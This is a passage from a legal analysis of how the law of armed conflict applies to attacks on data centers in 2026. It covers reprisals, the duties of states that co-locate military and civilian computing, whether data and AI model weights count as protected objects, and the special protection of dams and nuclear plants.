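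Even if the strikes had shut down every bot, the legal problem would remain. Mačák says that hosting bots or propaganda accounts is not by itself enough to make a data center a lawful target. The definition of a military objective requires a contribution to *military* action, and a post urging Ukrainians to accept any peace is aimed at political opinion. Posts against mobilization are a harder case, since they might leave the army with fewer recruits. But such a post affects the fighting only if people read it, believe it and then avoid service, so its contribution is indirect and the advantage of stopping it is hard to identify.

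A bot network would be taking part in military operations if it sent Ukrainian soldiers false orders during an attack, or collected the positions of their units from public posts for Russian artillery. Ukraine could cite that work as a legal reason to strike the data center that ran the network.

Another possible reason is that the strikes set Russia back in AI, as the headline of Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026), an Associated Press report, suggests. The October strikes made things harder for a Russian AI industry already short of chips and electricity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). But harm to an industry is not a military advantage, so Ukraine would have to show that the destroyed computers were supporting Russian forces, or were going to, for example by training a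 model that guides drones.

Rustem Klupov, a retired Russian colonel, told Sputnik that the strikes on Ukrainian data centers would soon affect both Russian advances at the front and Ukraine's approach to negotiations. Schmitt rejects the hope of forcing an enemy to negotiate as a military advantage, so only the effect on Russian advances can count as one.

### Retaliation and the ban on reprisals

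The attacks on Yandex were partly a message. A senior official familiar with the operation told *Politico* that the Ukrainians wanted to show Russia that both sides could play this game, according to Fakti.bg. In May, before the attacks on data centers began, Zelensky had similarly promised an "immediate and tangible" response if Russia returned to full-scale warfare, as Euromaidan Press' *Russia and Ukraine justify their strikes the same way* reports.

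In the law of armed conflict, a reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act that one party commits in response to the enemy's violation, to make the enemy stop. The traditional rules allowed reprisals only if the party tried other remedies first, kept its response in proportion to the original violation and stopped once the enemy obeyed the law again.

Under Article 52(1) of Additional Protocol I, civilian objects "shall not be the object of attack or of reprisals". The Protocol binds Ukraine, so if a Yandex data center was a civilian object, Ukraine could not lawfully destroy it in retaliation for Russian attacks, even illegal ones. If it was a military objective, Ukraine could lawfully attack it, subject to the rules on proportionality and precautions, even if its motive was retaliation.

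A government that calls its attack "retaliation" is therefore not necessarily admitting a violation. Ukraine also claimed a military purpose, so it could say that it chose the target for its military use and attacked when it did in retaliation. That defense works only if the claim about military use is true.

The drafters of the ban on reprisals chose to protect civilians even on the side that attacked first, because the people who lose their data or medical services in a reprisal are usually not the people who ordered the original attack. Reprisals also tend to continue when each side believes the other started it. The ban can still seem unfair to the side that suffers first. If Russia destroys civilian data centers and faces no consequences, Ukraine may believe that only similar damage in Russia will make it stop. But Russia went on attacking Ukrainian data centers after the October strikes,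 most recently in Dnipro in December, so Ukraine does not seem to have deterred it.

Iran is not a party to the Protocol, and lawyers dispute whether customary law contains the same ban. But Iran would have trouble meeting even the traditional conditions for a reprisal. The Intercept describes the attacks on Amazon as retaliation for the war that the United States and Israel had begun, but even an illegal war does not entitle its victim to break the rules on targeting. Iran might instead have cited unlawful American or Israeli bombing, but a reprisal for that would have to be against the state responsible, and the strikes damaged buildings in the Emirates and Bahrain.

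### Have states accepted data centers as targets?

The 2026 attacks are evidence that several governments consider data centers worth attacking. They are weaker evidence of what governments believe the law permits, and only a few states, all of them at war, carried them out.

The official reasons mostly support the existing test. Russia named a military use for site after site, Ukraine referred to military planning and communications, and Iranian state television cited support for the enemy's armed forces. A state that breaks a rule while claiming to comply generally confirms the rule, so even false claims would support the test. Governments would have had little reason to make these claims if they thought all data centers were lawful targets.

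Ukraine's statements also count against general acceptance of the view that every data center is a lawful target. Sybiha called Ukraine's digital infrastructure civilian in September, and Ukraine attacked Yandex in October. The statement and the attack are consistent if Ukraine believed that the Yandex sites were doing military work and its own were not. If Ukraine attacked only in retaliation, its conduct was inconsistent, but it still had not claimed that every data center is a target.

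The public does not know enough to judge the legality of most of the attacks. It does not know which programs were running in each building, what the attackers had learned about them, or how much civilian harm the attackers expected. The physical damage is also uncertain. Oleg Shakirov, a cyber policy researcher, told *Politico* that no one knew how badly Ukraine had damaged the Yandex sites.

The cases are an even weaker precedent for attacking frontier training campuses. Iran threatened Stargate, and Ukraine damaged machines that Russia could use for AI, but officials mainly justified the attacks by claiming that the sites were already supporting enemy forces. A government could not use that justification to bomb a campus with no military customer.

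## What the state that uses the data center must do to protect civilians

Most of the attackers in 2026 claimed that enemy forces were using the buildings they hit. If a claim was true, someone on the other side had chosen to put military work alongside civilian services such as banking and taxi apps, and the law of armed conflict regulates that choice too. In their March analysis in Just Security, Klonowska and Schmitt examined what the law requires of a military that stores intelligence alongside civilian data. Their October follow-up, *Data Centers at War* (2026), warns that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers and how well to protect them may determine the risks civilians face in a war.

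### The duties in Article 58

Article 58 of Additional Protocol I gives each party to a conflict three duties, all "to the maximum extent feasible". It must try to move civilians and civilian objects under its control away from military objectives, avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and take any other precautions needed to protect civilians. *Principle of precautions*, published by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defense center in Estonia, calls these duties "passive precautions" and the attacker's duties "active" ones.

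Customary law imposes nearly the same three duties, and these also bind the United States, Israel and Iran. In a 2025 policy brief on Gaza, Arne Willy Dahl cites them as Rules 22 to 24 of the ICRC's study of customary law.

The drafters had barracks and ammunition depots in mind, which an army places in a city by building them. An army can now place a military objective there much faster, since a commercial data center downtown may become one the same day the army moves a targeting model to it. The army can also move the model out again, so it has less excuse for leaving it there than it would have for leaving a barracks.

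Article 58 uses the word "feasible," which also appears in the rules for attackers. *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) describes a dispute over its meaning in those rules, which began when Britain signed the Protocol. Britain said that feasibility depended on all the circumstances, including those relevant to the success of military operations. This seemed to let armies put their own interests first. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it added humanitarian considerations.

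What the state must do depends largely on its alternatives. Dahl thinks Hamas could possibly have put its rocket launchers in orchards, but could hardly have resisted an invasion without positions in built-up areas, because Gaza has no forests or mountains to fight from. Similarly, an army with spare power and suitable servers on a base has a feasible alternative to a shared cloud site. An army whose only adequate chips are in one commercial building in the capital may have no feasible alternative this year, but that would be harder to claim after five years of buying AI services.

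**Duties before a war.** Some duties in the Geneva Conventions and their Protocols apply in peacetime, such as teaching the rules to soldiers. It is less clear whether Article 58 does, because it addresses "the Parties to the conflict", and in peacetime there are none. Gabija Grigaitė argues on the ICRC's law and policy blog that the principle of precaution can still require peacetime measures, including when states choose sites for new military facilities.

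Her example is a training area that Lithuania plans near its borders with Poland and Belarus. The armed forces compared seven sites, and the chosen one reportedly contains twelve residential buildings and one commercial building. But the government's explanatory note appears to count only people inside the boundary, and it gives no information about the surrounding population or nearby electricity, water and medical facilities. A government choosing a site for a military data center could easily make the same omission, since an empty site may still be across the road from a hospital.

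The law sets no minimum distance between a data center and civilians. Grigaitė says the distance needed depends on factors such as the weapons the enemy is likely to use and how many people live nearby. She concludes only that humanitarian considerations "should inform" planning, which is easier to defend than a strict legal duty to choose one site over another before any conflict exists. Still, a state that ignores these considerations in peacetime may have few feasible options left when war begins, and it would be strange if it could then use that lack of options, which it created, as an excuse.

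### When the defender breaks the rules

An army that had a suitable hall on its base but rented Hall 7 of the shared cloud site for convenience has probably violated Article 58. The attacker must still take precautions and respect proportionality, because Article 57 does not make either duty depend on whether the defender obeys the law. Article 51(8) expressly keeps both duties in force when the defender violates the prohibitions in Article 51, including the ban on using human shields. The hospital patients did not choose where the army ran its software, so its violation cannot remove their protection.

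As Quéguiner explains, a military objective remains open to attack even when the defender unlawfully shields it with civilians, because otherwise the defender would benefit from its violation. The attacker then has to consider whether an unshielded target would give it a similar advantage.

An army that chooses the shared site because it hopes the danger to patients will deter an attack is using human shields, which is a war crime under the Statute of the International Criminal Court. Most armies presumably rent commercial computing for its price and quality, and a poor choice of site alone does not prove an intention to shield. The ban on human shields also refers to civilians, so it applies less clearly to an army that hides a model among unstaffed bank servers.

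Lawyers disagree about whether the defender's misconduct affects proportionality. Under the British military manual, which Quéguiner quotes, the attacker may take it into account. In the earlier example, the attacker would still have to count all 14 expected civilian deaths but could argue that the harm should be judged more leniently. The passage concerns human shields, and its approach would be hard to apply to ordinary cloud contracts. Renting Hall 7 violates Article 58 only if the army had a feasible alternative, and the attacker will rarely know whether it did.

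### Ways to separate military and civilian computing

**Dedicated sites.** The most thorough measure is to give the armed forces their own data centers, as Microsoft does with its reserved Pentagon regions in Iowa and Virginia. The main drawback is idle equipment. If an army needs 2,000 chips on most days but 10,000 during 30 days of heavy fighting a year, it needs about 2,660 on average. An army that relies only on its own site must have all 10,000, nearly four times the average, while a shared cloud can rent the unused chips to civilians on quiet days.

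**Modular data centers.** An army can also put servers in containers and place them on a base or near the troops. In 2023, Amazon began offering a modular data center to Pentagon customers under the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract. A container with one megawatt for its computers could power at most ten 100-kilowatt racks, or 720 chips. That may be enough to run a finished model for a headquarters, but frontier training needs far more. Armies could therefore separate much of their inference this way while still depending on large campuses for training.

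**Separate halls and buildings.** SMEX describes Gulf operators that rent space, power and connectivity to companies with their own servers. An army could rent a hall on these terms and know exactly which machines it was using. On the prevailing view, however, an attacker may still treat the whole building as one military objective. A separate building with its own substation and cooling protects neighboring tenants much better, but requires duplicating equipment that the halls would otherwise share.

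The same choice arises on the training campus. If the defense ministry's training run is kept in one building, the other 17 remain civilian, but the model may take longer to finish, and the ministry may not be willing to accept that delay during a war.

An army that has to share data centers with civilians can at least avoid sharing them with hospitals and banks. Amazon's regions in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates each consist of several availability zones, groups of one or more buildings that the company keeps apart so that one incident does not stop all of them. An operator could confine military work to one zone and keep hospital and payment systems out of it. In a region with three zones, hospitals and banks would then have two for their live systems and backups, which would make them somewhat more vulnerable to an ordinary fire or power failure.

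Operators can also move civilian services to other data centers. On September 23, a Russian attack destroyed a Kyiv data center of the hosting company MiroHost, but only about one client in 20 was affected because the company had already reserved enough computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia (Chris Stokel-Walker, 2026, in a *Scientific American* article that Interfax-Ukraine published in Ukrainian). Its employees were in a shelter elsewhere. MiroHost had to pay for capacity that it might never have needed, but its case is the best evidence from 2026 that a precaution at a data center worked.

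If an army copies its targeting data to 20 sites shared with civilians, it may expose all 20 to attack. UNIDIR says that attackers must assess the military advantage of destroying a data center independently of any backups. On that view, which is disputed for perfect copies, each of the 20 could qualify as a military objective. *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) urges governments to disperse data centers geographically. That is good advice for civilian services, but armed forces should disperse their copies among military sites.

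In October, Russia's digital ministry approved recommendations for physically protecting critical data centers, according to The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground*. The recommendations sort the centers into three categories. The highest covers those whose damage would disrupt government functions for at least an hour. They call for new centers in that category to be built underground or in bunkers, and for existing ones to be made harder to see from the air and given layered defenses. The measures could raise providers' prices by as much as 10 percent.

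Cheaper steps include nets and screens around generators and ventilation units, which Stokel-Walker also mentions. Neither these nor a bunker turns a civilian data center into a military objective, because governments have good reasons to protect civilian data such as tax records. An anti-aircraft gun on the roof, however, is itself a military objective and may draw fire onto the building.

Public threats make it hard for a state to justify skipping some precautions. SMEX reports that ten days after the first Gulf strikes, Iran's Tasnim news agency published a warning that covered around 30 sites linked to companies such as Google and Nvidia. A government that controls the territory around a threatened site can at least plan an evacuation, help the operator reduce the night shift and ask hospitals to test their backups.

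### Data centers on bases and federal energy land

The United States has been opening federal land to AI developers. In a July 2025 executive order, President Trump directed the Defense Department to identify suitable sites on military bases and lease land for data centers. The same month, the Department of Energy selected four of its own sites for AI data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River.

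Whether moving computing to a military base protects civilians depends on whose computing is moved. If the armed forces move their own work there from a shared cloud site, they act in line with Article 58. The new building will be easy to classify as a military objective, but an attack on it will usually endanger fewer civilians than an attack on the shared site.

Putting a commercial campus on leased base land brings civilian servers and technicians closer to runways and depots that an enemy may lawfully bomb, although Rule 24 requires the defender to keep them apart. The lease does not make the campus a military objective if the campus has no military customer and its location has no military significance. But according to Just Security, lawyers disagree about civilian buildings inside an area target such as a base, so the operator would be relying on the enemy to take the more protective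 view.

Energy Department ownership does not by itself give a site military character. But Oak Ridge and Savannah River also do nuclear weapons work, so an enemy might have military reasons to attack nearby, and nuclear installations raise separate questions of special protection. The danger is remote for now. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* (2026) observes that a location inside a country as large as the United States protects a data center from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks.

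### Why armies may resist separation

In the earlier example, an attack on the shared building would kill 14 civilians. If the army moved its model to a separate building on a base, with three technicians on shift, an attack would kill those three instead, and the hospitals would keep their records. But the attacker would have little doubt about what the building is, and proportionality would seldom prevent the strike. An attacker who would have spared the shared site on a quiet day might therefore strike the separate one.

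An army could argue that separation is not feasible, since feasibility includes military considerations. It may cite the delay a move would cause or the lack of air defenses on the base. It cannot object that the patients would no longer deter an attack, because that would amount to claiming a right to use human shields. The army has to protect its model by other means, such as a bunker, camouflage or a spare copy on another base.

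Separating military from civilian computing also protects civilians less if the enemy does not believe the two are separate. Buzatu warns that putting military data and models in a shared commercial cloud makes civilian infrastructure a more plausible target. The enemy may still suspect a data center after the army has stopped using it, if the army leaves without announcing it. SMEX wants governments and operators to keep a clear firewall between military and civilian uses and to be transparent about it. A pledge not to attack civilian data centers would probably need both. Present law makes no exception for a data center that runs an army's targeting software, so SMEX's position that data centers should not be considered lawful targets is advocacy.

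### What companies can do

Article 58 requires the defending state, as a party to the conflict, to reduce the risk to civilians. A cloud company is not a party, so it has no general duty under the article to separate its customers, even if its technicians know more about the building than the defense ministry does. McKenzie and Massingham, in *Taking care*, say that designers of digital infrastructure must consider the state's obligation. This makes sense because a state can hardly separate military from civilian work on a system built to mix them.

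Companies may have duties from other sources, including national law and their contracts. Employees can also commit war crimes, for instance by knowingly helping an army use patients as shields. *In the Line of Fire* (O'Grady et al., 2026) describes growing risks for technology companies in conflict zones, including becoming targets and facing legal liability.

A state can pass much of its duty on to cloud companies by contract. The Pentagon already tells these companies where they may store its data, so it could also require them to keep its work out of buildings that host hospitals' computer systems. The contract could name the permitted buildings and forbid automatic transfers of military work to other sites, even those with spare capacity. A company could ask for the right to be notified before an army starts using a site for combat operations, which would give it time to move civilian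 customers. Such terms are hard to enforce if, as Google executives feared, the company cannot see what an army does on its cloud.

Disclosing which data centers do military work is harder. If a company with 20 data centers published an audited list of 17 that do none, an enemy would know which three to examine. The armed forces would object, and a false or outdated entry could make the enemy distrust the whole list. The company could instead tell hospitals and banks privately that a building has a military tenant, or promise them one that has none. These customers, who have the most to lose, could then move their systems before an attack, though the enemy's targeting staff would not receive the information.

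## Whether data and model weights count as objects

A missile that hits a data center destroys servers, which are objects on every view of the law, but a cyber operation can delete or corrupt the data on those servers without damaging the hardware. Article 52 of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks on civilian *objects*. If data is not an object, an army may be free to erase civilian records that it could not lawfully burn if they were on paper. It may also be free to erase the weights of a civilian AI model, because they are data too.

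### The Tallinn experts and Mačák's reply

Most of the experts behind the 2013 *Tallinn Manual* concluded that data is not an object. *Military Objectives 2.0* (Mačák 2015) explains their reasoning. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties gives the words of a treaty their ordinary meaning, which the experts thought excludes anything intangible in the case of "object". They also cited the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which describes an object as something "visible and tangible". A minority objected that armies could then delete valuable civilian datasets without breaking the rules on targeting. The majority replied that the minority was describing what the law ought to be.

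Mačák relies on the same Convention but also applies its other tests, context and purpose. He begins with the 1987 commentary, which appeared two years before the invention of the World Wide Web and contains the word "computer" only twice. The commentary uses "visible and tangible" to distinguish objects from the aims of a military operation, such as victory, and in his view its drafters were not thinking about data at all.

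He then argues that the meaning of "object" can change. In 2009 the International Court of Justice presumed that when states use a generic term in a treaty of continuing duration, they intend its meaning to evolve. The French and Spanish texts of the Protocol, which are as authoritative as the English, use *biens* and *bienes*, meaning goods or property. Several French-speaking legal systems recognize intangible *biens*.

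On context, Mačák points out that Article 52(2) concerns things an enemy can destroy, capture or neutralize. Data fits because an investigator can establish whether a file is intact, as with a bridge but not with enemy morale. The Protocol's purpose is to better protect war victims, and excluding data would expose civilians to new dangers.

The point about French and Spanish is the weakest, since the other four official texts use a word like "object". The argument from purpose is much stronger. An army may delete the enemy's military data on either view, so treating data as an object mainly adds protection for civilian data and restricts the attacker little.

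Schmitt, who chaired the *Tallinn* group, objects that if data counted as an object, deleting an innocuous e-mail would be an unlawful attack, and that states would not accept such a limit. Mačák compares the e-mail to an equally innocuous paper letter, which is plainly an object. Armies do not mount operations to burn one civilian letter, but letters do burn when an army attacks a post office that enemy soldiers have occupied. In that case the attacker weighs the loss of the letters under the proportionality rule, and it could do the same with e-mails.

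Propaganda is harder to reconcile with Mačák's position. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 12*, a hypothetical armed group deletes a press agency's files and replaces them with calls to defect. States often run psychological operations of this kind, and *Scenario 12* suggests that their long, unopposed practice may have created a customary exception. If that exception is necessary, "all data is an object" may be too broad a description of what states accept.

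The ICRC takes an intermediate position that focuses on essential civilian data. Its examples include medical data, tax records, bank accounts, companies' client files and election lists (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026, *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, UNIDIR). The ICRC accepts that the legal question is unresolved but argues that leaving such data unprotected would defeat the purpose of the law. The weights of a model that reads hospital scans would have a good claim to count as essential, unlike those of a model that writes advertising copy.

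According to Mačák, Heather Harrison Dinniss limits her argument to "operational-level data", or code, and leaves out "content-level data" such as tax records. Model weights probably belong with the code, because they determine what a model does with each request.

### What states have said

Few states have taken a side on whether data is an object. In July 2026, Biggio and Kastelic counted 11 that had addressed the question in published positions. Two say that data is not an object, seven treat it as one to some degree, and two want further study.

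Two states, Israel and Denmark, say that data does not count as an object. CCDCOE adds Chile, which gave its view in answer to a questionnaire from a committee of the Organization of American States. Israel says that only tangible things can be objects, but it applies the targeting rules when deleting data is likely to cause physical damage or injury. Denmark says, in the position that the Cyber Law Toolkit reproduces, that destroying data can amount to an attack if death, injury or physical damage is foreseeable, and possibly if an object relies on that data to function.

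On the other side, Costa Rica argues that civilian data deserves the protection the law gave to the same records on paper. France protects "content data", including bank and medical data. Germany, Austria and Colombia accept that data can be a civilian object or a military objective, and Romania provisionally takes the same view. CCDCOE also lists Norway and Finland on this side, but Finland's statement is weaker evidence than the others because Finland only asks for "constant care" to protect civilian data. Brazil and Switzerland have left the question open.

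The Toolkit's list of published positions on data includes none from the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine or Iran. The majority is clear, at seven states to two, but the 11 states that have published positions are too few to establish a customary rule.

Talks at the United Nations have not settled the matter. A working group that finished in 2025 noted only that more states had published their views, according to Biggio and Kastelic. A permanent UN forum, the Global Mechanism, took over in 2026. In its July statement *Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026), the ICRC asked states there to focus on cyber operations that cause non-physical damage and on protecting digital data.

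The ICRC and six states also lead the Global Initiative, a separate process meant to strengthen political support for the law of armed conflict. Its group on cyber operations published a draft in April 2026. Zhou (2026), in *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict*, still described the application of the targeting rules to data as a central issue under discussion. In November the ICRC released guidance from the Initiative, which ICRC's *More than 160 states developed practical steps to uphold humanity in war* (2026) describes as practical steps to strengthen respect for the law. ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric told the states gathered in Geneva, "We don't need stricter rules", according to Arab News' *Red Cross chief urges international law respect amid rampant abuses*. Such guidance may bring states' views closer together, but it does not oblige Israel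 or Denmark to change its view.

### When a cyber operation is an attack

Even if data is an object, most of the targeting rules apply only to "attacks", which Article 49 of the Protocol defines as "acts of violence against the adversary". *“Attack” as a Term of Art in International Law* (Schmitt, 2012) distinguishes this from the "armed attack" that gives a state the right of self-defense under the UN Charter. Lawyers widely agree that an act can count as violent because of its effects. Using malware to set a substation on fire is therefore an attack, even though typing the command is not violent. States disagree about which effects are enough.

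According to CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, Israel, Denmark and Peru require physical damage or injury for an operation to count as an attack. For Israel, a loss of function counts only if it is a step toward physical damage, as when a power cut at a military airfield makes an aircraft crash. Most of the *Tallinn* experts went slightly further and also counted a loss of function if restoring it requires replacing physical parts.

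The ICRC considers any operation designed to disable a computer to be an attack. France agrees, and includes operations that only temporarily stop the computer from providing its service. The CCDCOE lists New Zealand with France, but New Zealand requires a loss of function "equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack", which Biggio and Kastelic understand to mean a permanent loss.

Some states set an even lower threshold for an attack. Germany includes harmful effects on stored information, even if the machine keeps working, and Costa Rica thinks that encrypting data in a ransomware operation could qualify. Of the 24 states that mention the concept of attack in their published positions, Biggio and Kastelic classify six as restrictive and 12 as expansive. The other six do not take a clear position.

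Some rules still apply to an operation that falls short of an attack. Article 57(1) requires constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects in all military operations. Article 48 requires the parties to direct their "operations", not only their attacks, against military objectives. But CCDCOE notes that not everyone accepts this wording as customary law, so it is unclear whether it binds the United States, Israel and Iran.

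Whether data counts as an object can matter less depending on how a state defines "attack". If an attacker deletes the weights of a model that is answering requests, the server can no longer provide its service. France could treat the deletion as an attack on the server, which is undoubtedly an object. The status of data matters more when the model is in storage and no machine depends on it.

### Four operations against model weights

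The published positions discuss medical files and tax records, so applying them to model weights requires some inference. Each copy of a model also needs its own assessment. The copy on an army's classified network may be a military objective while an identical copy that answers students' questions is civilian. If soldiers and students use the same copy, under Germany's position that copy can become a military target, and the attacker must then consider the students' loss under the proportionality rule.

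Copying a model's weights leaves the owner's copy intact. Germany says that intruding into a network and copying data is not an attack, and Mačák doubts that misappropriation is the kind of harm the definition covers. Biggio and Kastelic add that the law allows cyber espionage against civilians. An army can therefore steal a civilian developer's weights during a war without violating the targeting rules. But if the intrusion foreseeably corrupts other civilian files, a state that regards data as an object has to treat the corruption as incidental damage.

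Suppose a party to a conflict deletes a company's only copy of a new model, which the company has not started to use. On the restrictive view, the deletion is not an attack because nothing physical breaks, and the duty of constant care is the main limit on that party. On the expansive view, the deletion is an unlawful attack on a civilian object.

If the weights belong to an army's targeting model, the attacker may delete them whether or not data counts as an object. Those who consider data an object also require the weights to meet the definition of a military objective, which should be easy if no other copy exists. CCDCOE reaches a similar result for a database on the readiness of warships, because losing it would force the navy to divert resources to restoring the information. If the army has other copies, the attacker faces the same dispute about military advantage as when bombing one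 of several identical sites.

An attacker might corrupt the weights so that the model passes its routine tests but fails in use. Mačák treats altering data like deleting it, so on the expansive view this is an attack. On the restrictive view, whether it is an attack depends on the physical consequences, which may be worse than those of deletion because people go on trusting the model. If a waterworks uses a civilian model to set chlorine levels, corrupting the model could poison people and would be an unlawful attack on both views.

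Sabotaging a military model can also kill civilians. For example, a saboteur's changes could make an enemy targeting model mistake apartment blocks for barracks. The enemy must still verify its targets, but if the saboteur can foresee the deaths, it should count them in its own proportionality assessment. If deleting the model would give the saboteur a similar military advantage with less danger to civilians, the duty to take precautions favors deletion.

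**Halting a training run.** Suppose an attacker crashes the software that coordinates 100,000 chips on a civilian campus. The last saved copy of the model is six hours old, so the company loses 600,000 chip-hours of work and restarts the run the next day. The status of data hardly matters here, because the attacker has disabled the computers. France and the ICRC would call this an attack, which would be unlawful because the campus is civilian. On the restrictive view it is not an attack, though Article 48 may still prohibit it.

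The two views again lead to the same result if the operation breaks equipment. Biggio and Kastelic describe malware in a power grid's control system that is likely to start fires in two data centers, and conclude that it is an attack under either view. If the run is for the enemy's defense ministry, the attacker may halt it under both views. Under the expansive view, the attacker must also show a definite military advantage, which is difficult if the delay is only six hours.

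In the table, the restrictive view is that data is not an object and that an attack requires physical damage. The expansive view is that data is an object and that loss of function is enough for an attack. The table covers only operations that injure nobody and break no hardware. "Lawful" means lawful provided that the attacker respects proportionality and takes precautions.

| Operation | Civilian weights, restrictive view | Civilian weights, expansive view | Military weights, restrictive view | Military weights, expansive view |
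|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Not an attack | Not an attack | Not an attack | Not an attack |
| Deleting the only copy | Not an attack, but constant care applies | Unlawful attack | Not an attack | Lawful if the weights are a military objective |
| Corrupting | Not an attack, but constant care applies | Unlawful attack | Not an attack | Lawful if the weights are a military objective |
| Halting a training run | Not an attack, but Article 48 may prohibit it | Unlawful attack on the computers | Not an attack | Lawful if the computers are a military objective |

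### Bombing a building that holds civilian data

The status of data also affects physical strikes. If an army's model is a military objective separate from the building, an attacker may be able to erase the model without bombing anything. When an attacker can choose between several military objectives for a similar advantage, Article 57(3) requires it to choose the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least. Biggio and Kastelic conclude that the expansive view may therefore require an attacker to choose a cyber operation against the data.

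If the attacker does use a missile, it has to decide whether lost civilian data counts as harm. Suppose the defense ministry's training run occupies one building on the campus, and the attacker expects the blast to wreck a storage cabinet in the building next door. The cabinet cost $1 million and holds the only copy of a commercial model that cost $500 million to train. The attacker counts the cabinet on either view, but counts the model only on the expansive view. The law does not measure harm by training costs, but losing the model could make the harm excessive if the strike would delay the ministry's run by only a few days.

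If the company had a second copy in another city, it would lose little more than the cabinet, and the two views would lead to nearly the same result. Some of the data at Amazon's damaged Gulf sites had no such copy.

The restrictive view leaves a bigger gap for public records. If a strike destroys a city's only land registry, residents may spend years in court over who owns which house. But if nobody dies and nothing else breaks, a commander who takes the restrictive view gives the lost records no weight. Hospital records are different, because a patient's foreseeable death counts even if the data itself does not. CCDCOE lists Denmark and the United States among the states that count such indirect effects.

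If the registry is in the same building as the army's servers, the attacker can, on the US and Israeli view, leave the building's civilian halls out of the proportionality assessment. But if a dataset is an object in its own right, it is arguably no more a part of the building than the letters are part of Mačák's post office. A state that held the US and Israeli view of buildings and also accepted data as an object might have to count the registry's records but ignore the servers that store them. Israel avoids this odd result by denying that data is an object.

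A warning could save some civilian data. A connection of 100 gigabits per second can transfer about 22 terabytes in 30 minutes, enough to copy 11 models of two terabytes each. But the army could also copy its own two-terabyte targeting model in less than three minutes, which would defeat an attack meant to destroy the only copy.

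## The protection of dams and nuclear plants, and how far it reaches AI data centers

Article 56 of Additional Protocol I is stricter than the proportionality rule. It can forbid an attack on a dam, dyke or nuclear power station no matter how much the attacker would gain, even if the enemy's armed forces are using it. AI data centers are not among the installations it lists, but some stand beside nuclear plants or run on their electricity, so the article can affect whether an attacker may bomb the data center, the reactor or both.

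### What Article 56 prohibits

The article covers "works or installations containing dangerous forces, namely dams, dykes and nuclear electrical generating stations". The dangerous forces are the water behind a dam or dyke and the radioactive material in a nuclear plant. The word "namely" makes the list exhaustive. Janakan Muthukumar's *From Iran to Zaporizhzhia* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) points out that the list leaves out research reactors and much other nuclear infrastructure. A small reactor built to power a data center would be covered because it generates electricity, but a uranium enrichment plant is not.

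The ban applies only if the attack "may cause" a release of the dangerous forces and, as a result, severe losses among civilians. In *Dangerous forces* (2022), ICRC legal advisers Zeith and Giorgou emphasize the word "may". They say that the ban can apply even if the attacker does not expect these consequences, and that the attacker must establish that the attack cannot cause them. The losses include deaths years later from radiation or contaminated food.

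Suppose a planner estimates that an attack has a one in 50 chance of causing a radioactive release, and expects a release to kill 5,000 civilians. Under the proportionality rule, the planner might treat this as 100 expected deaths and weigh them against the military advantage. Article 56 prohibits the attack without this weighing, because a release is possible and the civilian losses would be severe.

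The same ban covers other military objectives "at or in the vicinity of" a listed structure, such as an artillery battery beside a reactor. The article does not specify how near the objective must be. Its protection ends only under narrow conditions, which differ slightly for each kind of target.

| Target | Conditions that must all be met before protection ends |
|---|---|
| Dam or dyke | It serves a purpose other than its normal function; it gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations; an attack is the only feasible way to end that support |
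| Nuclear power station | Its electric power gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations; an attack is the only feasible way to end that support |
| Military objective nearby | Its use gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations; an attack is the only feasible way to end that support |

The difference between the rules for dams and nuclear plants could matter for data centers. If generating electricity is part of a dam's normal function, the dam keeps its protection even when its turbines power an army's servers. A nuclear plant, however, can lose its protection because of the electricity it supplies.

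Zeith and Giorgou place the support required to end the protection well above what makes an object a military objective. "Regular" excludes occasional supply, "significant" means the support has an important effect on the military operation, and "direct" means the connection is close and immediate. Even if the protection ends, the attacker must respect proportionality and take all practical precautions against a release of dangerous forces. Zeith and Giorgou find it hard to imagine how an attack could be lawful if it released radioactive contamination that spread with the weather.

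Article 56 also requires the parties to try to avoid placing military objectives near the listed structures, apart from weapons that only defend them. It forbids attacking the structures in reprisal. A party may mark them with three bright orange circles in a row, but an unmarked structure has the same protection. The operator of an ordinary data center has no right to use this sign.

### The weaker customary rule and the American objections

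The United States, Israel and Iran never joined the Protocol, so any special protection in their conflicts has to come from customary law. In *Works and Installations Containing Dangerous Forces (Rule 42)*, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012) set out what they consider the customary rule, which requires a party to take "particular care" when attacking these structures or installations near them, to avoid releasing dangerous forces and causing severe civilian losses. The ordinary rules already forbid attacking such a structure if it is a civilian object, but if it is a military objective, Rule 42 allows an attack that Article 56 might prohibit outright.

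American officials have objected to Article 56 since the 1980s. *Unofficial United States Guide to the First Additional Protocol* (Richard, 2019) collects their statements. The Joint Chiefs of Staff found "so many defects, both in concept and in drafting" that they considered the article militarily unacceptable. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* permits attacks on dams and nuclear plants that comply with the ordinary rules, but suggests extra precautions, such as waiting for weather that would limit the spread of dangerous material.

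Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser at the time, gave the most detailed criticism. He objected that Article 56 does not account for the value of the target, that nobody knows how many deaths count as "severe", and that the ban applies even if the attacker takes great care. He also argued that the drafters overlooked modern power grids, in which nobody can say which customer receives the electricity from a particular plant.

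Sofaer is right about the grid, but the rule is still usable, though inconvenient for an attacker. Zeith and Giorgou say that a plant feeding a pooled grid does not directly support military operations merely because the armed forces draw power from that grid. On their reading, an attacker that cannot trace the electricity must leave the plant alone.

Their disagreement about arms factories is harder to resolve. According to Sofaer, the negotiating history indicates that a plant can lose its protection by supplying power for the "production of arms, ammunition, and military equipment." Zeith and Giorgou say that supplying the defense industry does not count as direct support. The words "direct support of military operations" fit Zeith and Giorgou's reading better, since a factory is a step removed from the fighting. But a state that took the opposite view would have some evidence for it in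 the negotiating history.

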